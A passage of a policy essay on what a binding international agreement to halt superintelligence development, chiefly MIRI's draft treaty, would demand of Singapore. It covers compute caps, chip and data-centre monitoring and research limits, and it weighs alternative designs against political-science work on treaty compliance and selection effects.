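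Singapore has been more active in non-binding efforts on the wider military use of AI. In 2023 it endorsed the first call to action from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits and a separate American-led declaration. It then co-hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul and endorsed its outcome document. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the Security Council that Singapore takes part in the REAIM process and supports a joint statement on AI by ASEAN's defence ministers (*Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, 2025).

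Under these texts, governments should keep people responsible for military AI and test systems properly, but each government judges its own conduct. This suits Singapore, whose armed forces expect AI to make them more precise and better informed. Its small population is another reason to want machines that do the work of soldiers.

The voluntary approach is losing support among the large powers. The third summit took place in February 2026, after what SIPRI records as a delay of several months. Only about a third of the countries present backed its declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Several delegates blamed tensions between the United States and Europe.

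Balakrishnan has singled out the use of nuclear weapons as a decision machines should never make. In September 2026, Garekar reports, he asked the General Assembly whether it wanted a person or an AI to control the nuclear button. Singapore has no nuclear weapons, so it would give up nothing by accepting a binding rule on this point. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be a harder test of its willingness to accept binding rules, because it could restrict equipment that Singapore's forces may want to buy.

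## What would a binding AI agreement ask of Singapore?

No government has adopted a treaty that limits advanced AI, so the best guide to what one would require is a proposal. The most detailed public draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and fear that building it with present methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

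The draft is a long way from becoming law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in a July conference version that the political will for it does not yet exist. It is still a useful test for Singapore because parts of it come from treaties that Singapore already obeys. MIRI's *Summary* traces the opening promise to the NPT, and the challenge inspections and dispute procedure to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

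### How much training the draft allows

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its answers. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | approval in advance, then monitoring |
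| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | banned |

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold slightly below that level to account for better algorithms.

A developer who needs approval must report all training code and data and estimate the run's FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities and can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

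The speed of the chips determines how easily someone could break these limits. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision, but real training runs lose time moving data between chips. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the maximum. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second, and they reach 10²² in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. The same arithmetic gives the other times:

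| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 320 | 22 hours | 9 days | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because their owner would need years to complete a banned run. Using the chips more efficiently would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 per cent of the maximum speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

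### Singapore's own models

Singapore's national language models, SEA-LION, are small by world standards, but most of them are large enough for the draft to cover. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme based at the National University of Singapore, develops them for Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third version. The team takes a model that a foreign company has released and continues training it on regional text. The draft counts this as further training, which it caps at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the main ban's threshold.

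A standard estimate of a model's training FLOP is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. The table applies this to SEA-LION and to Sailor 2, a model from the Singapore technology company Sea. The token counts come from *SEA-LION* and from *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building Southeast Asian models cheaply.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
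|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3, from Meta's Llama | 8 billion | 200 billion | 0.96 × 10²² |
| SEA-LION v3, from Google's Gemma | 9 billion | 200 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |
| SEA-LION v4, from Alibaba's Qwen | 32 billion | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |
| Sailor 2, from Qwen | 20 billion | 500 billion | 6 × 10²² |
| SEA-LION v4, from Gemma | 27 billion | 500 billion | 8.1 × 10²² |

These rough figures leave out later fine-tuning. Even so, only the smallest model falls below the level at which American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the training. The largest used about four-fifths of the cap, so the cap would have prevented the team from training a model a quarter bigger on the same text.

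*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes newer models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger one has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, which reduces the compute needed for training. Training it would reach 10²² FLOP at about 140 billion tokens and the cap at 1.4 trillion. AI Singapore's training raised its score on a test of Southeast Asian languages from 49.30 to 63.44. Under the draft, Singapore could still make improvements like this, but it would need permission and could use only methods on the approved list. The team's methods included online on-policy distillation, in which a model produces answers and learns from another model's assessment of them.

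The ban would probably hurt Singapore more through its effect on foreign developers. AI Singapore's progress depends partly on better starting models from American and Chinese companies. If those companies stopped training larger models, AI Singapore could adapt the existing ones further but would get few better ones. Government agencies and businesses that buy AI would also be limited to roughly what exists when the agreement begins.

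### Chips and data centres

Under the draft, any group of connected or neighbouring AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be at a site declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The limit the United States adopted in November 2026 for data centres that serve Chinese companies is about 47 times as high.

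The National Supercomputing Centre's ASPIRE 2A+ system has 320 H100s, 20 times the draft's limit. By the arithmetic above, it could complete a banned training run in three months. Researchers could keep using it, but under continuous monitoring.

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips in Singapore's commercial data centres, but Nvidia's sales figures give a rough ceiling on yearly deliveries. Its revenue was about US$130 billion in the year to January 2025, and less than 1 per cent of that, or under US$1.3 billion, came from products delivered to Singapore. At about US$31,000 a chip, that would buy at most 42,000 H100s, and a thousand H100s could complete a banned training run in a month.

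A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips needs about 1.5 megawatts, including servers and cooling, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity that Singapore had in 2024. Electricity use alone would therefore not reveal a hidden cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about those with 1,000. Singapore would have to find the smaller ones through sales records, compulsory reporting and inspections.

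Owners would keep their chips and could use them for inference, which means running a finished model. Inspectors could install cameras and measure power use. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because today's training methods need much faster connections than inference does. Clusters smaller than 1,000 H100s would have to move into a manageable number of shared sites, where their owners would use them remotely. Singapore's small size would help, since every data centre is within about an hour of an international airport, well under the 12-hour limit the draft suggests.

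The timetable would be harder to meet. Singapore took thirty months to prepare for the Additional Protocol, while the draft agreement gives each member 120 days from its entry into force to register and consolidate its clusters. Singapore could again change its laws before joining, but the draft bars non-members from buying AI chips, so a long preparation could mean a long period without new chips.

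The draft would also change how chips pass through the port. Members must give 14 days' notice before any AI chips move, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer. Singapore would have to end its permit exemption for AI chips that only change ships there, and refuse most shipments to non-members.

A less noticeable clause, which could affect much more trade, bars members from sending other advanced chips to non-members unless the technical body authorises and tracks the sale. The draft defines "advanced" as made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. Singapore's electronics traders would need this approval constantly if few countries joined, but only for a few shipments if nearly all did, so Singapore has a commercial reason to want as many members as possible.

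The draft also covers factories. Inspectors would follow AI chips and their high-bandwidth memory from production to installation, and members would halt production wherever monitoring was not feasible. In January 2025, the American company Micron broke ground on a US$7 billion plant in Singapore to package this kind of memory. The plant would have a good chance of staying open, because the draft allows chip production to continue. However, the technical body could restrict where the plant's products go.

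### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on computing would fail without a limit on research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about two chips within two years to give the same protection, and ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous.

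The draft restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the computing it needs. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips, methods of making them, and training AI across scattered sites. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Each member would need an agency to enforce the rules. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

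Singapore's export law already controls emailing a sensitive design abroad, but it does not stop an engineer from creating the design in Singapore. The new limits would extend to research at universities that Singapore has spent years building up. *OpenSeal* is near the boundary because its purpose is to build a useful model cheaply. Officials would probably allow it, since the draft targets dramatic savings in computing and progress towards superintelligence. But a cautious university might ask officials first or drop the project.

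Some research would grow instead, because the draft calls for better ways to verify what chips are doing and for work on making AI safe. Singapore already promotes itself as a centre for AI safety, so it could compete for that work. It would still become somewhat less attractive to researchers who want to build more capable systems.

### Inspections and action against outsiders

Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. Each member could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. Singapore already accepts such inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China must both agree to an inspection, which gives Singapore some protection from a hostile request but also lets either country block an inspection that Singapore wants elsewhere.

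Members must also help with, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop others from building superintelligence. These start with diplomacy and sanctions but can extend to cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as a provocation.

Singapore could meet this duty by standing aside, much as it can decline any operation under the PSI. But if Malaysia or Indonesia stayed out of the agreement, Singapore would already have promised not to obstruct action against a neighbour. ASEAN's members have long promised not to interfere in each other's affairs, so this could be the hardest clause for Singapore to defend in the region.

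### A council of two

The United States and China are the Executive Council's only initial members. They choose the head of the technical body, can veto its decisions and can amend the agreement if both agree. An amendment could therefore bind Singapore without its consent. Before leaving the agreement, a country must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its covered chips under supervision.

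Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects where AI power lies and can decide quickly. Their proposal allows for more members, and only council members pay for the regular budget. Singapore would save some money, but it would have less say than in any of its weapons treaties.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets nearly the same limits but gives small states much more influence. Every member has a vote in a yearly conference. Ten of the 15 council seats are elected, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five. A training run below the ban threshold can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. In return, all members share the costs, and a council majority can order a challenge inspection. This arrangement is closer to the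 OPCW's and would suit Singapore better.

The table compares the duties in Scher and colleagues' version with Singapore's closest existing commitments.

| Duty | Closest existing commitment | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on training | NPT and CWC bans on making weapons | limits on something Singapore already does |
| Approval above 10²² FLOP | licences for scheduled chemicals | foreign inspectors approve each run |
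| Clusters above 16 H100s in declared sites | declarations and inspections of chemical plants | continuous monitoring; some equipment has to move |
| Tracked chip transfers | export permits | full coverage of passing cargo; approval from an outside body |
| Monitored chip production | CWC inspections of factories | tracking of each AI chip until installation |
| Research limits | controls on sending technology abroad | bans on research, teaching and publication at home |
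| Challenge inspections | CWC challenge inspections | access within 24 hours; two states decide |
| No obstruction of action against outsiders | voluntary PSI operations | a binding duty that covers cyber and military action |
| Withdrawal after 12 months | SEANWFZ Treaty's one-year notice | loss of covered chips on leaving |
| Council of the United States and China | supplier groups' lists, which Singapore chooses to copy | amendments without Singapore's consent |

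Most of these duties extend something Singapore already does for chemicals or exports, but the caps, the research limits and the council would be new. No weapons treaty has made Singapore give up an activity it valued or stopped its universities from working in a broad field of civilian research. The NPT gives five nuclear powers a privileged status, but they cannot amend it on their own.

### Lighter and narrower designs

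Other proposals would let large training runs continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty in which developers above a computing threshold must pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would run the system, and member states would have to pause any project whose risks the institutes judged unacceptable. Singapore has such an institute, so it would help supervise the system as well as comply with it.

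The effect on Singapore's developers would depend on the threshold, which Scholefield and colleagues leave to the institutes. The proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. With a threshold of 10²¹, even the smallest model in the table above would be almost ten times over the limit. With a threshold of 10²⁵, the largest would be at less than a hundredth of the limit, and the audits would apply almost entirely to foreign companies. Singapore's cloud providers would still have to identify their customers and report on them.

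This design would disrupt Singapore much less but might achieve less. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe, so an audit could miss a dangerous ability. A government that fears human extinction would probably want the stricter draft, while one more worried about misuse and accidents might accept audits.

Alternatively, the United States and China could begin alone. Scher and colleagues sketch a route that starts with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The two countries would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and notify each other of major training runs. Other countries could voluntarily disclose their large models and data centres in the same format, and binding limits would come later.

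Singapore would have little to give up in the early stages and could practise reporting before it became compulsory. But it would join after Washington and Beijing had settled the forms, thresholds and inspection methods. Singapore has accepted export control lists set by others before, but those lists never covered its own research.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would use chips as both reward and penalty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless an international agency had found that country's AI rules satisfactory. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. The agreement would need only a few active participants, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and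 South Korea.

The training rules would hardly affect Singapore's developers, since Belfield's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, over 1,000 times the largest estimate in the table. But the government would have to regulate and track data centres in Singapore. Belfield argues that members would not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with weak rules. Singapore would have a strong reason to join but would dislike China's exclusion, and Belfield concedes that the plan could increase tension with Beijing.

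*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that would start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, limit imports of AI services from them, and jointly impose heavier penalties if a country crossed agreed lines. At first, Singapore would have to apply these measures to both the United States and China, which supply most of the AI it uses. It has never taken on a comparable risk under a weapons treaty.

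| Design | What Singapore would gain | What it would lose | If it stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | supervised access to chips; one agreement that includes both great powers | better future models; freedom of research; control over later changes | no new AI chips; possible sanctions |
| Threshold with audits | a role for its safety institute | some privacy for cloud customers; possible delays to new models | less influence over tests and standards |
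| US–China guardrails first | time to prepare; lower tension | influence over the basic rules | little immediate effect |
| Secure Chips Agreement | a steadier supply of chips | tracking costs; some goodwill in China | no large purchases of advanced chips |
| Middle-power coalition | a say from the start | easy access to American and Chinese AI | trade restrictions, growing with membership |

The penalty for staying out matters more to Singapore than to most countries. In an article about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI suggests denying them chips and banning imports of their AI services. Singapore has no domestic source of advanced AI chips, and the ones it owns will wear out or become outdated within a few years. MIRI admits that smaller countries may hesitate to join because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies. It proposes that wealthier members help lower-income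 ones with the costs, but Singapore is too rich to expect that help.

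## How much can a treaty record predict?

Singapore has kept the weapons treaties it joined, apart from some delays. But governments mostly join treaties they expect to obey, so a good record may reflect a careful choice of treaties more than a willingness to accept burdensome obligations. This makes the record a weaker guide to Singapore's conduct under an AI agreement than it would be if governments joined treaties at random. Political scientists call this problem a selection effect, and they have argued for three decades about how much of the world's treaty compliance it explains.

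### Easy treaties

In *On compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the optimistic assumption that governments generally intend to keep their agreements. They argue that governments usually fall short because of vague treaty language, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes outside their control, so technical help, better ways to settle disputes and more openness should work better than punishment. They accept that nobody can prove their assumption, because no empirical method can establish how well states comply with international agreements in general.

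Some of Singapore's known shortfalls fit this account, such as the broadly worded sanctions rule in the Chinpo case and the late statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permit exemption for cargo that only changes ships does not fit, because Singapore could tighten it but has apparently prioritized the port's speed.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that most states comply with most treaties but doubt that this proves much. They compare treaties to the music a school orchestra chooses. If a school cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent and the orchestra still makes few mistakes, the rehearsals may have been useless or the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces, and counting mistakes alone can't show which.

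One measure of a treaty's difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Members of a shallow treaty gain almost nothing by cheating, so they comply without much enforcement. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation.

Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariff for a time. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

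Many American arms treaties since 1945 look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The second agreement, in 1979, allowed both arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and its members broke it more often. Italy and Japan, for example, each built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced.

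The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are hard to reconcile with this argument. They made deep cuts, including about 40 per cent of the strategic warheads covered by one treaty, but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it also lets them discount some of the best evidence against their theory.

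A later review of 224 studies supports their general caution. One of the reviewers says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that treaties have "mostly failed to produce their intended effects". The review found that trade and finance treaties were an exception.

The NPT required very little of Singapore beyond what it would have done anyway, and the Chemical Weapons Convention required somewhat more. A cap on AI training would require more than either. If Downs and colleagues are right, the penalties in an AI agreement, such as a ban on selling AI chips to non-members, would predict Singapore's behaviour better than its treaty record does.

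### Does signing change behaviour?

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons tried to measure the effect of this legal promise, and found that countries that had made it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not.

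*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) re-examined data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for the others. But about four years before countries accepted the article, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually urged a country to accept only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

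Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If those who take it differ from those who don't, comparing the two groups mixes the drug's effect with the effects of those differences.

Von Stein used a model with three equations. One estimates which countries accept the article. The other two estimate which countries impose restrictions, one for countries that have accepted it and one for those that have not. The model allows for unmeasured influences on both decisions, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the apparent effect. Acceptance made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country removed them, and made almost no difference later.

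In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government joins because it expects to comply, but it also stakes its reputation, which gives it a reason to keep its word when circumstances change. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model almost perfectly predicts which countries have accepted the article, which makes the estimates unreliable. And they showed that her other changes, especially how she accounted for time, explained most of the difference from the original result.

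For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins paired countries that had similar histories but differed in whether they accepted the article. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 accepting countries they started with. In the year after acceptance, the matched accepting countries were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their counterparts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1 points.

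Their reply weakens von Stein's figures more than her argument. Matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured, and the interval is too wide to show how strongly the promise constrained governments. However, both sides agree that treaties screen out many governments that don't intend to comply.

If Singapore ratified a demanding AI agreement, that would therefore be good evidence that it meant to comply. The two sides would disagree about what would happen if its interests later changed, for instance if data centres began moving to a neighbour outside the agreement. Von Stein's results suggest that the promise alone would do little to keep Singapore complying. Simmons and Hopkins would expect it to try harder to comply than a country that had promised nothing. Neither study lets us predict whether Singapore would join.

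### Why states joined the NPT

Governments joined the NPT for different reasons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the American policy institute CSIS, describes countries that never wanted nuclear weapons and lost nothing by joining. Other countries wanted the weapons but gave in to pressure from allies, offers of nuclear technology and the fear of isolation. A third group joined under one set of leaders and regretted it under the next. A list of members doesn't show which group a country belongs to, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Singapore almost certainly never wanted nuclear weapons.

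When a country joined the treaty depended on outside conditions as well as its own wishes. Some governments were reluctant to give up the option of building nuclear weapons until they had some assurance that others would comply, which wide membership and strong inspections helped to provide. The United States and the Soviet Union also bribed and threatened some of their client states into signing.

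*A subtle call to greatness*, a study of American policy in the early 1990s, argues that the end of the Cold War increased this pressure because countries outside the treaty could no longer use superpower rivalry to evade it. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs when it joined in 1991, so, as with the IMF article, the change in behaviour came before the legal promise.

Singapore ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, after the first wave of members but long before the American campaign of the 1990s. The timing is therefore weak evidence that Singapore was either eager to join or pressured into joining.

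### What the NPT changed

Researchers have also tried to measure whether the NPT stopped anyone from seeking nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, 6 of 13 earlier statistical studies associated the treaty with less proliferation, while the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. Such studies are fragile because there have been few nuclear programmes. Governments also keep these programmes secret, so a new discovery about when one began can change a result.

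Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection in a 2016 study described by CSIS. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, then paired members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

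CSIS considers this study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any study of this kind can settle the question. An unmeasured difference between governments that joined the treaty and those that didn't would have to be large to reverse the result. Secret nuclear ambitions could be such a difference, because they affect both whether a government joins and what it does later.

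The NPT probably restrained some of its members, which is encouraging evidence that a treaty could restrain AI development. But the NPT could restrain only governments that might otherwise have wanted nuclear weapons, so Singapore's compliance adds little to that evidence.

### Trade as a common cause

Lupu, Fuhrmann's co-author, compared states' treaty choices across several policy areas in *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?* (2016). Trade was the clearest and most consistent predictor of which treaties a state preferred, even for many treaties unrelated to economics.

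Singapore depends on trade more than almost any other country, so its weapons treaties and commercial agreements may all reflect the same interest in an open and predictable world. If so, its many memberships are largely repeated evidence of that interest. The same interest would still give Singapore a reason to support an AI agreement that kept technology moving between members, but not necessarily one that restricted the technology itself.

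States' reasons for adopting strategic trade controls are harder to separate. Resolution 1540 made such controls compulsory, so a government that passed its law afterwards may only have been complying. Singapore passed its law earlier, which is better evidence of willingness, though the trade talks with Washington and the fear of terrorism may also have played a part.

A government's capacity to enforce its laws probably matters too. In the Peddling Peril Index, countries score much better on average for their laws than for their enforcement. Chayes and Chayes would expect this pattern if governments lacked trained officers and money. Downs and colleagues could reply that some governments pass a law to satisfy others and then avoid the burden of enforcing it. The average scores fit both explanations. Singapore is rich and well organised, so a lack of capacity is a less convincing excuse for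 its weak points than for a poor country's.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why a long list of easy treaties is weak evidence. All the probabilities in it are invented.

Suppose that a state is either committed or opportunistic, and that the two are equally likely at the start. A committed state makes real sacrifices to exercise restraint, while an opportunistic one joins a treaty only when it has to give up little. Each observed action multiplies the odds that the state is committed by the probability that a committed state would act that way, divided by the probability that an opportunistic one would.

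If a committed state joins a treaty that requires little of it with probability 0.98, and an opportunistic state does so with probability 0.95, then each such treaty a state joins multiplies the odds that it is committed by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Three treaties multiply the odds by about 1.10, which raises the probability that the state is committed from 50 to 52 per cent.

Suppose the state then does something that requires a substantial sacrifice, which a committed state would do with probability 0.6 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.3. This doubles the odds that the state is committed, to 2.20 to 1, which is a probability of 69 per cent (2.20/3.20). It would take about 22 treaties that require little sacrifice to move the odds as far.

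The calculation treats each act as separate evidence, but the acts may share a cause, such as close ties with Washington. Suppose that half the states of each type have such ties, and that Washington rewards states for cooperating:

| Act | Committed, with ties | Opportunistic, with ties | Committed, no ties | Opportunistic, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a cheap treaty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
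| Does the costly act | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

The averages for each type are the same as before. But if we know the state has close ties with Washington, the easy treaties no longer count as evidence, because both types would have joined them all. The demanding act multiplies the odds of commitment by only 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. The chance that the state is committed falls from 69 to 60 per cent.

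A second burdensome act would double the odds again, raising the 69 per cent to 81 per cent, if the state did it for reasons unrelated to the first, but it would not raise the probability further if Washington had obtained both acts in a single bargain.

Refusing a treaty that demands little can shift the estimate more than joining several. In the original example, a committed state refuses such a treaty with probability 0.02 and an opportunistic state with probability 0.05. A single refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the state is committed by 0.4, which would cut the 69 per cent to 47 per cent. Singapore's decision not to sign the TPNW would lower the odds this much only if signing would have required little of it. If signing would have strained defence ties with the United States, many committed states might also have refused.

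The best evidence would be an act of restraint that required a significant sacrifice and that Washington did not reward. Singapore's record contains no clear example. Its export law, its work in the PSI and its measures against Russia all pleased the United States. The Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone required little sacrifice, and the chemical inspections benefited Singapore commercially.

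### Two readings of Singapore

On the favourable reading, Singapore accepts international rules because it depends on them. A small trading state cannot protect itself or its shipping routes by force, so it benefits when larger countries accept limits. This would explain why Singapore ratified the test ban without waiting for the great powers, and why it changed its laws before it accepted the Additional Protocol. It would also explain its measures against Russia, which none of its neighbours adopted. A government that thinks this way might accept some loss from an AI agreement to preserve the wider system of rules.

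A sceptic could argue that Singapore has never given up anything it wanted. It renounced weapons it was not building and opened its chemical plants to inspection on terms that protected its industry. In the Proliferation Security Initiative, it kept the right to refuse any request. It left most transhipped goods free of permits, and it stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons though it already met the treaty's prohibitions. On this view, Singapore supports rules that mainly limit other countries. A cap on AI training or a ban on some AI research would be its first serious test, and Singapore would probably fail it.

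The favourable reading better explains Singapore's response to Russia, because Singapore acted even though Russia's veto of UN action gave officials an easy excuse to do nothing. The sceptical reading better explains the transhipment rules. Both predict that Singapore would join an AI agreement that required little of it, so only its behaviour when restraint means giving up something it values can show which reading is right.

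| Future decision | If Singapore accepts costs to support rules | If it joins only when joining is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for AI chips that change ships in the port | introduces them without an American reward | introduces them only to secure its own chip supply |
| IAEA inspections of a future reactor | keeps granting access when it becomes inconvenient | tries to narrow access |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | gives up some equipment its forces want | stays out, or insists on an exception for that equipment |
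| Talks on an AI convention | offers limits on its own models and data centres | seeks exemptions for them |
| A broad AI agreement that Washington opposes | joins despite the pressure | stays out |

New chip permits could come soonest, but they would now be weak evidence. The American licence rule of November 2026 has given Singapore a commercial reason to introduce them, so both readings predict the same decision. Singapore's decision on whether to join a treaty on autonomous weapons would be more informative, especially if the United States stayed out, because joining would mean giving up equipment without pleasing Washington.
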